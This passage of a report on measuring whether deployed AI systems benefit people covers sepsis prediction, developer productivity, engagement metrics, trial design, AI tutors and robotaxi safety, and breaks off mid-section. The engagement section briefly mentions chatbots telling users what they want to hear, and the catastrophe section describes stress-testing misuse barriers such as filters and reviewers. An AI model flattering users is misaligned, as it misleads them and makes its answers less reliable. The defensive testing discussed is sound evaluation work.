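The real product closest to the hospital's tool is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

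In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its positive results were correct.

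That second figure means about eight flagged patients for each real case. *Transforming sepsis management*, another review, gives a figure of about 109 alerts per case. The figures differ largely because the model can raise many alerts about one patient, and because an alert may count as correct only if sepsis follows within a few hours. A seller would naturally quote the lower figure, even though the higher one is closer to the number of alerts nurses have to handle.

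Epic and its critics also disagreed about how to define sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, so a warning might count as a success even if doctors had already started treatment. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

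Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old version. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the following 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version.

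The new model is clearly a better predictor, but the study was not designed to show whether fewer patients die. Its accuracy figures also have a weakness, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A warning can prompt those orders and so make itself look correct. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived and that all four systems had used the old alerts before, so the distortion is probably small.

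Running the model silently avoids the problem, because clinicians can't react to a score they never see. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a model silently for 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis. "Precision" here is roughly the share of warnings that are correct, averaged over all alarm settings.

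| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

A developer could choose SEP-1 to get a high AUC, or Sepsis-3 to get high precision, without falsifying anything.

The choice of patients matters as much as the definition. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to rule out. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. There was no such drop when they counted only predictions made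 before blood cultures or antibiotics were ordered. The lower figures are more relevant to a hospital that wants to warn its ward nurses about patients nobody is worried about.

### Speed and value in software work

People's own impressions are the easiest metric to collect, but they can be far off. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether each task could be done with AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

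Earlier field studies reported gains of 14–51%, but they counted lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposed changes). AI can raise all of these counts without helping programmers get more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having programmers define each task before they learned whether they could use AI for it.

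This result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for newcomers, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that its estimate was probably "a bad proxy" for the real effect. The method had worked well months earlier, so a scheme needs to recheck its metrics as people change how they use a product.

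Even a correct measure of speed may overstate the benefit. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR attributes this to people using AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. The answers about value are also self-reported, and some were probably inflated. Seven people reported at least a tenfold change on two or more questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

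Epoch AI, another research group, has tried a newer proxy. It has three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This is better than counting lines, since padding shouldn't take an engineer long to reproduce. But a change that would take an engineer a long time can still be useless.

### Engagement and wellbeing

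Consumer apps commonly measure engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that engagement was never a good proxy for wellbeing, even before social media companies started chasing it. It tracks attention and revenue. They see the same pattern in chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, which raises satisfaction scores but makes the answers less reliable.

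A rise or fall in use can be a good or a bad sign. A patient may stop opening a migraine app because it is useless or because her headaches have gone. A lonely man may talk to a chatbot for three hours a day because it comforts him or because he has stopped seeing his friends. Usage figures alone don't show which explanation is right, even if nobody is trying to manipulate them.

Engagement can still be a reasonable proxy when using the product is itself the treatment. If trials have shown that certain exercises relieve back pain, and an app guides patients through those exercises, then more completed sessions probably mean less pain. That would no longer hold if the developer gave patients a voucher for each session and they ran the app without doing the exercises.

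### A set of metrics for the hospital

The hospital would need more than one metric, but a long list would be hard to interpret. The hospital could choose one primary outcome, which the tool has to improve, and a few guard metrics, which the tool must not make much worse. The thresholds below are invented, and each applies to the difference between patients treated with the tool and similar patients treated without it.

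| Role | What the hospital counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Serious adverse events within 30 days of admission, among all patients | At least 10% fewer |
| Guard metric | Deaths from any cause within 30 days | No increase beyond a small stated margin |
| Guard metric | False warnings | At most 1,500 per 10,000 patients |
| Results by group | Serious adverse events by ward, age, sex, ethnicity and time of day | No group's rate rises by more than 5 per 1,000 |

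The primary outcome is defined to rule out ways it could improve without patients doing better. The hospital counts events among all patients, not only those the tool flagged, because a nurse who answers a warning leaves another patient unattended. It counts events for 30 days wherever the patient is, because otherwise it could improve its figures by sending people home early. The doctors who classify the events shouldn't know which patients the tool was used for.

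Deaths are a guard metric because a hospital may record a cardiac arrest only when staff try to resuscitate the patient. If the tool's warnings lead more patients and their doctors to agree against attempting resuscitation, recorded arrests will fall even though the tool hasn't saved those patients' lives. The decision may still be right for them.

The results by group can change the verdict. The version of the tool that brings the total down to 170 passes on the primary outcome, but it fails if it raises the geriatric ward's rate from 20 to 30 per 1,000. The hospital should decide beforehand that failing a guard metric or a group limit outweighs success on the primary outcome, because the developer will otherwise argue the opposite. It should also apply group limits only to groups large enough for a change to be more than noise.

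Thirty days of follow-up is long enough for most harm from a missed warning to appear in a patient. The study itself should run much longer, perhaps a year, because nurses may answer every warning in the first month and ignore half of them by the sixth.

Having only one primary outcome makes it less likely that a useless tool will pass by luck. Suppose such a tool has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to improve any given metric. If the developer can pick the best of ten unrelated metrics after seeing the results, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Guard metrics don't create this problem, since they can only count against the tool. But ten of them, each with a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, would wrongly fail a good tool about 40% of the time, so the hospital should keep that list short too.

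For the same reason, everyone should agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, if events fall by 4%, the developer will claim that 4% is clinically meaningful, and hospital managers who have already bought the tool may be glad to agree. Participants in the NIST workshops saw a need for baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review, and Rao and colleagues list both as missing from current practice.

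The hospital should also record how quickly nurses arrive and how many warnings they answer. These figures shouldn't decide whether the tool passes, but they would help explain a failure. If the number of events doesn't drop and nurses ignored most of the warnings, the developer knows what to fix.

### Who should define benefit

There is no standard list of benefits to choose from. Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories, which cover whether a system works as intended, runs consistently, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules and promotes human flourishing. They identify "defining metrics for beneficial impacts to humans" as a gap in the last category. They collected practitioners' views and did not survey what companies do, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues also find no mature, widely adopted metrics for whether AI helps the people it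 affects.

The developer knows best what its tool can do, but it will tend to propose metrics it expects the tool to pass. The hospital knows its wards, but it may care more than its patients do about freeing beds. A verifier that chose the metric and then graded the tool on it would make value judgements that nobody had authorised, and might favour whatever it was good at measuring. A public authority has the legitimacy to decide and can hold competing products to one definition, but it has less direct knowledge of the wards.

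Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to define benefit. They argue that a certificate of benefit isn't credible if the people the system is meant to serve had no part in defining it. Involving them also has a practical advantage, because patients notice things that experts miss. A committee of doctors, for example, might never think to count how often false alarms wake someone at night.

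The main difficulty is that patients disagree. Some would accept any number of interruptions for a slightly lower risk of cardiac arrest, while others would prefer uninterrupted sleep. Patients who volunteer for a panel may also be healthier and more confident than those on the geriatric ward. Consulting patients produces a better list of outcomes but doesn't settle how to weigh them.

METR's survey defined value as whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable, so its results depend heavily on who answers. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers rather than individual workers. Managers may well judge output more soberly, but they are less likely to notice that a tool has made the work tedious.

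It makes sense to divide the choice of metric among several parties. Patients, relatives and nurses can say which benefits and harms belong on the list. The regulator can set limits that no hospital may waive, such as how much extra risk any group may bear, and the hospital can decide how large an improvement would justify the price. The developer then states which outcome it claims to improve. The verifier checks the proposed metric against the five tests and may reject it if it fails, but not merely because the verifier would have valued a different outcome.

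### Metrics for one use and scores for many

Metrics made for one hospital are of limited help to a buyer comparing products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want results standardised enough for consumers and governments to rank AI systems by trustworthiness. Rao and colleagues, however, report pressure towards use-specific metrics, because monitoring depends heavily on how a system is used. One workshop participant complained that their organisation couldn't build a common monitoring tool because every use had its own metrics.

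The sepsis studies show how a ranking could mislead. The same Epic model had an AUC of 0.82 at one health system and 0.92 at another, and the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. If a rival product had an AUC of 0.87 at a fifth hospital, nobody could tell whether it was better or worse than Epic's, because the difference might come entirely from the patients.

Schemes can standardise definitions without scoring every product on one scale. All warning tools could use the same definition of a serious adverse event, the same 30-day period and the same rule about counting every patient. Each hospital would then compare its tool with its own ordinary care. Buyers would still need to be careful when comparing results from different hospitals. Suppose one tool reduces events from 200 to 170 per 10,000 at one hospital, and another reduces them from 120 to 100 elsewhere.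 The first prevented more events, but the second prevented a larger share (17% against 15%). A fair ranking would require running both tools in similar hospitals, or preferably in the same one.

Products with different purposes are even harder to compare. A single score for a hospital tool and a maths tutor would require weighing cardiac arrests against exam results, and as Mukundan and colleagues point out, no statistical fit can show that the weights are right. A scheme could instead grade the strength of the evidence, giving a controlled comparison of outcomes a higher grade than a survey of satisfied users. Buyers could see from the grade how well the developer's claim had been tested, but they would have to read the claim itself to learn how much good the product does.

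## How to show that the system caused the outcome

Suppose the hospital's primary outcome is serious adverse events, and it counts 170 per 10,000 patients in a year with the warning tool, down from 200 the year before. The hospital can't tell from these counts whether the tool prevented 30 events per 10,000 patients or none, because nobody saw how the same patients would have fared without it. Every study design needs a substitute for that missing comparison, and some substitutes are much better than others.

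### Before and after

The easiest comparison is with last year's patients, but it is weak evidence that the system caused the outcome. The count of events could also fall because the hospital hired more nurses, had a milder flu season or started sending its frailest patients elsewhere. Staff may also record events differently once they know that managers are watching the number.

Hospitals tend to buy tools after a bad year. If the long-run average is 200 events a year, luck alone will produce 220 or more about once every twelve years. Managers who then buy a useless tool will probably see about 200 events the next year and credit the tool with preventing 20. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Schools face the same problem when they pick pupils for remedial maths because of a low test score, since many of those pupils would score higher next time without help.

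A before-and-after change can be convincing if it is huge and sudden. Nobody would need a trial if cardiac arrests almost stopped in the week the hospital switched the tool on. But a 15% fall over a year has too many other possible explanations.

### Silent running

The hospital can run the tool on current patients without showing anyone its warnings, as Dutta and colleagues did with their sepsis model. Nurses carry on as usual, so false alarms put no patient at risk.

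A silent run shows how many patients the tool flags, how early it flags them and how often it is wrong. If nurses record when they first notice a problem, the run also shows how often the tool would have flagged it before they did. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 160 of the 200 patients who had an event, but a nurse had already noticed the problem in 60 of them. The tool could therefore have averted at most 100 events. If that maximum had been 8, the hospital could have stopped at the silent run, because false alarms from the tool cause 10 events even with its safeguards.

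This makes silent running an easy way to reject a bad tool. It can't show whether a good predictor helps patients, because nobody acts on the warnings. It also can't show whether nurses would ignore the warnings or leave other patients to respond to them.

### Matched comparison

To study what happens when staff do act, the hospital can compare wards that use the tool with similar wards that don't. Analysts can match the wards on staffing and on patients' ages and illnesses, but matching doesn't remove differences that nobody measured.

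*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But pupils who practise every week may be more motivated, and might have done better without the tutor. Comparisons of heavy and light users nearly always have this weakness, because people choose how much to use a product.

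#### Waymo and human drivers

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a matched comparison on a much larger scale. Its latest update covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five American cities up to the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of an average human driver over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse (55 fewer). The figures for serious crashes imply that Waymo's cars had about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58.

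Waymo did this analysis itself. According to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and the crash data also go to federal authorities. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It compared about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. The institute's 68% doesn't contradict Waymo's 82%, because the institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police rather than injuries. In Austin, however, Waymo's cars had the higher crash rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis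 Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Neither study randomly assigned trips to robotaxis or human drivers. Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, and if those roads are easier, people would crash less on them too. But the roads could account for the whole 95% difference only if people were twenty times safer on them than on the benchmark's roads, which is hard to believe. The evidence that the cars reduce serious injuries is therefore strong, although the exact percentage is less certain. The size of the benefit also depends on which driver a robotaxi replaces, because professional taxi drivers are less likely than the average driver to be drunk or in their teens.

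A 15% fall in events at the hospital is much easier to attribute to other causes, so a matched comparison that convinces people about Waymo might not be enough for the warning tool.

### Staggered roll-out

A hospital that intends to give every ward the tool can do so in stages, using the wards still waiting as the comparison. Suppose half the wards start in January and the rest in July. Between the previous half-year and this one, the rate of serious adverse events falls from 2.0% to 1.5% on the early wards and from 2.0% to 1.8% on the waiting wards. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two changes:

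(1.5 − 2.0) − (1.8 − 2.0) = −0.3 percentage points.

With a before-and-after study, evaluators would have attributed the full 0.5 to the tool. The waiting wards show that 0.2 of it came from something else, such as a mild winter.

This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between wards and for changes that affect the whole hospital. It assumes that without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If the keenest ward managers volunteer to go first, their wards may already have been improving. Drawing lots for the order avoids this problem and makes the roll-out a kind of randomised trial.

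Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, used this design in courses with 7,200 students. They invited instructors to build whatever AI aids would suit their classes, from practice tutors to role-play with simulated clients, and drew lots to decide which classes would start at once and which would wait one teaching term. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the waiting classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. (Such an interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.)

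The researchers dropped classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments changed substantially during the study. They planned this in advance, so they couldn't pick the classes that suited them. But if building AI aids led some instructors to rewrite their exams, the rule would have removed those classes mainly from one side of the comparison, which could bias the result. The design also can't show effects that take years to appear, because the waiting classes soon get the AI too.

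### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to get the system or not. Any differences between the two groups at the start are therefore due to chance, even in characteristics nobody measured, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. None of the other designs protects against unknown causes in this way.

Randomisation doesn't prevent the system from affecting the comparison group, though, and at the hospital this could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the hospital randomises individual patients, so that half the patients on each ward have the tool. A false alarm draws a nurse away from a nearby patient, who is equally likely to be in either group, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A tool that averts 6 events per 10,000 patients and causes 10 would appear to prevent 6, although it actually adds 4.

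The hospital should therefore randomise whole wards. If nurses also answer alarms on neighbouring wards, the hospital may need to work with other hospitals and randomise entire sites.

### How many patients a trial needs

Serious adverse events are rare, so a trial needs many patients to distinguish a real fall from luck. The standard formula for the number in each group, or arm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

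where p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which means that a tool with no effect has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to help or harm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0167) ÷ 0.003² ≈ 31,600.

| Rate with the tool (2.0% without) | Patients in each arm |
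|---|---|
| 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 1.7% | 31,600 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 1.0% | 2,300 |

The hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, so it would need more than six years to enroll enough patients in both arms to detect the fall to 1.7%. If it stopped after one year, with 5,000 patients in each arm, it would miss a real effect of this size about four times in five. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that a tool doesn't work.

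Randomising wards instead of patients again raises the number of patients needed, because patients on the same ward share nurses and tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 500 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.001, the trial needs about 1.5 times as many patients, or 47,400 in each arm. Nine or ten hospitals could recruit them in a year.

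Sometimes no events occur during a study. Suppose the tool runs for 1,000 patients and no patient dies because of a false alarm. If the true risk per patient is p, the chance of seeing no deaths among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is the largest risk still reasonably compatible with the result. Solving for p gives the bound of about 3/n mentioned earlier, which statisticians call the "rule of three". For 1,000 patients, the upper bound is 3 deaths per 1,000, or 30 a year at this hospital. Even if Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a death, the upper bound would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the average for all American driving.

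### Better, or merely no worse

A superiority trial tests whether the new system is better than the comparator. It succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference favours the new system. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether the new system is not worse by more than a set margin. The researchers choose this margin before the trial starts, as the largest deterioration they would tolerate. The system passes if the confidence interval excludes any larger deterioration.

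The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden shows how different the two conclusions are. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

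The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had not detected and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a margin of 20% for showing that AI was not worse, so the interval had to exclude a ratio of 1.20, which it narrowly did. But the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

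Much of the publicity missed this. ecancer, a cancer news site, wrote that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The 12% comes from about 82 women diagnosed in one group and 93 in the other. By the formula above, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small.

The trial found a statistically significant rise in sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening catches), from 73.8% to 80.5%. The share of healthy women who were correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. These results are encouraging, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds slow-growing cancers that would never have made a woman ill, so the rise isn't proof that women live longer or need less treatment.

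A finding of "no worse than current practice" supports the claim that switching to the system adds no more harm than the margin allows. It can't support a claim of benefit, because a system that does nothing would also pass. If the hospital's tool never raised a warning, patients would fare as they do under ordinary care, and a large enough trial would show the tool to be non-inferior. Careless trials make non-inferiority easier to show and superiority harder, because they make the two groups more alike, as when half the nurses forget to switch the tool on.

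Non-inferiority can be part of an argument for benefit if the system also improves something else. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI in MASAI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and a screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it for that reason. The margin is then the most extra harm the programme would accept in exchange. A 20% margin on a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women allows about 35 more per 100,000. Deciding whether to accept that many is a value judgement, and patients should have a say in it.

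### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials can still produce conflicting results, as three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 did. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one in Tennessee schools, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports one at the University of Maryland.

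| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Pupils below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Product | Gemini's tutoring feature in half of maths lessons | Khan Academy maths practice with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | Chatbot on the course website |
| Comparator | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial lessons, some with other software | Same or similar courses without the chatbot |
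| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One term |
| Effect in standard deviations | Maths scores up 0.26 | Maths scores up 0.06–0.08 a year | Final grades down 0.37 |

The Sierra Leone trial was well designed for a study that the developer helped run. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests, and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be large or close to nothing. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test, so at least 126 enrolled pupils missed it. That could bias the result if weaker pupils dropped out of one group more than the other.

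AI may not have caused any of the gains in Tennessee. The pupils received Khan Academy's exercises and the tutor together, and Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from the same exercises without a tutor. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers to "anchor on" 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. But a school can only assign the programme and can't guarantee that pupils will take part all year, so 0.06 to 0.08 is the better guide to the effect it would get.

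The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. The fall of 0.37 standard deviations comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the fall was 0.29, which is not significant at the 5% level. In a critique titled *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the chatbot. If those students alone accounted for the fall of 0.37, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student almost to the bottom of the class.

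Either the chatbot's presence changed the behaviour of students who never used it, or something else lowered the grades. With only 30 instructors, chance could have put more of the strict markers in one group. The trial gives some reason to doubt that adding this chatbot helped, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, partly because only two instructors had the chatbot set to guide students rather than give them answers by the end of term.

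#### Whether a result transfers

The products in these trials differed in more than their underlying models. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson around Gemini and then led a class discussion, while in Maryland, students had a link they could ignore. A school that buys Gemini after reading only the Sierra Leone trial may therefore not see its pupils gain the same 0.26.

The gain also depends on how skilled pupils are at the start. In Sierra Leone, each additional standard deviation of initial maths skill raised the gain by 0.195. A pupil one standard deviation below average would therefore have gained only about 0.06, close to the gain for pupils below grade level in Tennessee. The trials are too different for this match to prove anything, but a school with many struggling pupils has good reason to expect less than the headline figure.

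Li and colleagues suggest that AI helped in their trial because the instructors designed the tool themselves, while in other studies researchers imposed a uniform one. This may be right, but the Maryland instructors could also choose their chatbot's materials and settings, and most left it in its default mode. The trials differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from the results alone which difference mattered.

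A second school can at least check whether it shares the conditions behind a result. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in Gemini classrooms used the tutor for at least the planned 12 hours. If a two-week pilot at the second school shows that most pupils never open the tutor, the school shouldn't count on the same gain.

### What an update should trigger

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November 2025, about three weeks before the Sierra Leone trial ended. Google and Fab AI defend allowing the change on the grounds that an ordinary classroom would also use the latest version. Their result is therefore a fair estimate for the service as pupils received it, including the update. It doesn't show whether the newer model was better or worse than the older one, and it is even weaker evidence about models that Google had not yet released.

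Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should continue after deployment, drawing on incidents and evidence from real use, because one-off checks become outdated. But counting outcomes is a slow way to notice a bad update. Suppose an update cancels the benefit of the hospital's tool, so that events rise from 170 a year to 200. The monthly count would rise from about 14 to 17, but chance alone routinely moves it by 4 in either direction, so the hospital might need a year to be reasonably sure that events had increased. If the update doubled the number of warnings, anyone counting them would know within a week.

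The response should therefore depend on what the update changes, and the scheme should fix it in advance.

| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that could plausibly affect patients | A new colour for the warning screen | Keep monitoring; the finding stands |
| Which patients the tool flags | A retrained model that raises about as many warnings | Retest silently against the version in the trial before switching over |
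| What staff do, or where they use the tool | Twice as many warnings, or use on a children's ward | The finding expires until a new comparison of outcomes |

The retest needs limits too. The scheme might require the new version to flag at least 95% of the deteriorating patients that the trial version flags, at least as early and with no more false alarms. If the new version fails, the hospital can keep the trial version and the original finding.

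Unfavourable findings should expire too. Low use was a leading explanation for the small gains in the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy's tutor. In January 2026, before the last part of the trial, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, and after the trial it redesigned the product so that the tutor is active throughout practice. The redesigned tutor may be better or worse than the trial version, so it needs its own test.

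A finding also needs an end date even if the developer changes nothing, because the hospital's ordinary care may improve in the meantime.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

Developers often object that when a system changes rapidly, the version tested will be obsolete by the time the trial ends. In the Sierra Leone trial, this happened within eight weeks.

Some randomised trials are slow because the outcome they measure is rare. A trial of the hospital's tool has to run until enough cardiac arrests have occurred, but so would a matched comparison or a staggered roll-out. Replacing the trial with one of these weaker designs would save little time and make the answer less reliable. Where the outcome is common, as with exam scores, a randomised trial can be quick.

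Staged approval is one remedy for the rest of the problem. The hospital could run the tool silently for a month, switch it on in two wards, and then add the other wards in random order under a provisional approval. Each step would have a written condition for stopping. A new version would start with its own silent run while the old one stayed in use. The University of Maryland did something like this when, according to Barshay, its provost asked for the trial before offering the chatbot to all 40,000 students.

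Another remedy is to keep randomising. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns university students to different AI tutors, adds new models as companies release them, and measures how much the students improve on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Its comparison groups have a human tutor or no tutor. A new model doesn't need a new trial, because the recruitment, tests and comparison groups are already in place. However, *StudentBench* uses a loose standard for calling an AI tutor equivalent to a human one. The difference between them must be less than 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, so an AI tutor could pass while being worse than a human by almost the entire gain in Sierra Leone.

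Hospitals could set up something similar for warning tools. If thirty hospitals like this one each kept a randomly chosen tenth of their wards on ordinary care, they would have a better than 80% chance each year of detecting a drop in the event rate from 2.0% to 1.7%, even after allowing for patients on the same ward tending to have similar outcomes. But if the tool works, those wards would together have about 90 avoidable events a year, which is hard to justify once everyone is confident of the benefit. The hospitals could then randomise wards between the old and new versions of the tool, and bring back an ordinary-care group only when a finding expires.

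### Catastrophes

No one can ethically cause a catastrophe to measure how often one would occur, and years without one are weak evidence of safety when a single event could kill millions. By the rule of three, a system would have to run for about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

Verifiers can still test the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. If someone could use an AI system to help make a biological weapon only by getting past a filter, a human reviewer and a supplier's checks, verifiers can attack the filter thousands of times, send the reviewer disguised requests, and place harmless test orders with the supplier. They can also randomise some of these tests, for example to learn whether reviewers catch more bad requests when software highlights suspicious passages.

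Combining the results is the weak point, because the barriers may not fail independently. If each of the three barriers fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. But suppose that in 1 of every 100 cases where the filter fails, the request is disguised well enough to fool the reviewer and the supplier too. All three then fail together about once in 100,000 attempts, ten thousand times as often. Testing each barrier separately would never reveal this, so verifiers should also attack all three at once and investigate every near miss for causes that the barriers share.

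Limiting early use can also help, but only with harms that grow with the number of users. Releasing a faulty medical chatbot to only 1,000 people limits how many it can mislead, but a small release offers little protection against a system that could help a single user start a pandemic. For such a system, a verifier can report which barriers withstood which attacks, how hard the attackers tried, and which routes nobody tested. Those findings support a judgement that the risk is low, but they don't give a measured rate of harm.

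## What makes a verifier independent, and who should choose and pay it

Even in a well-designed trial of the hospital's warning tool, the verifier has to decide whether a brief collapse counts as a serious adverse event, whether to leave out a ward that forgot to switch the tool on, and how prominently to report a small rise in deaths. A verifier who hopes for a good result can bias each decision slightly without lying, and the errors will all favour the tool.

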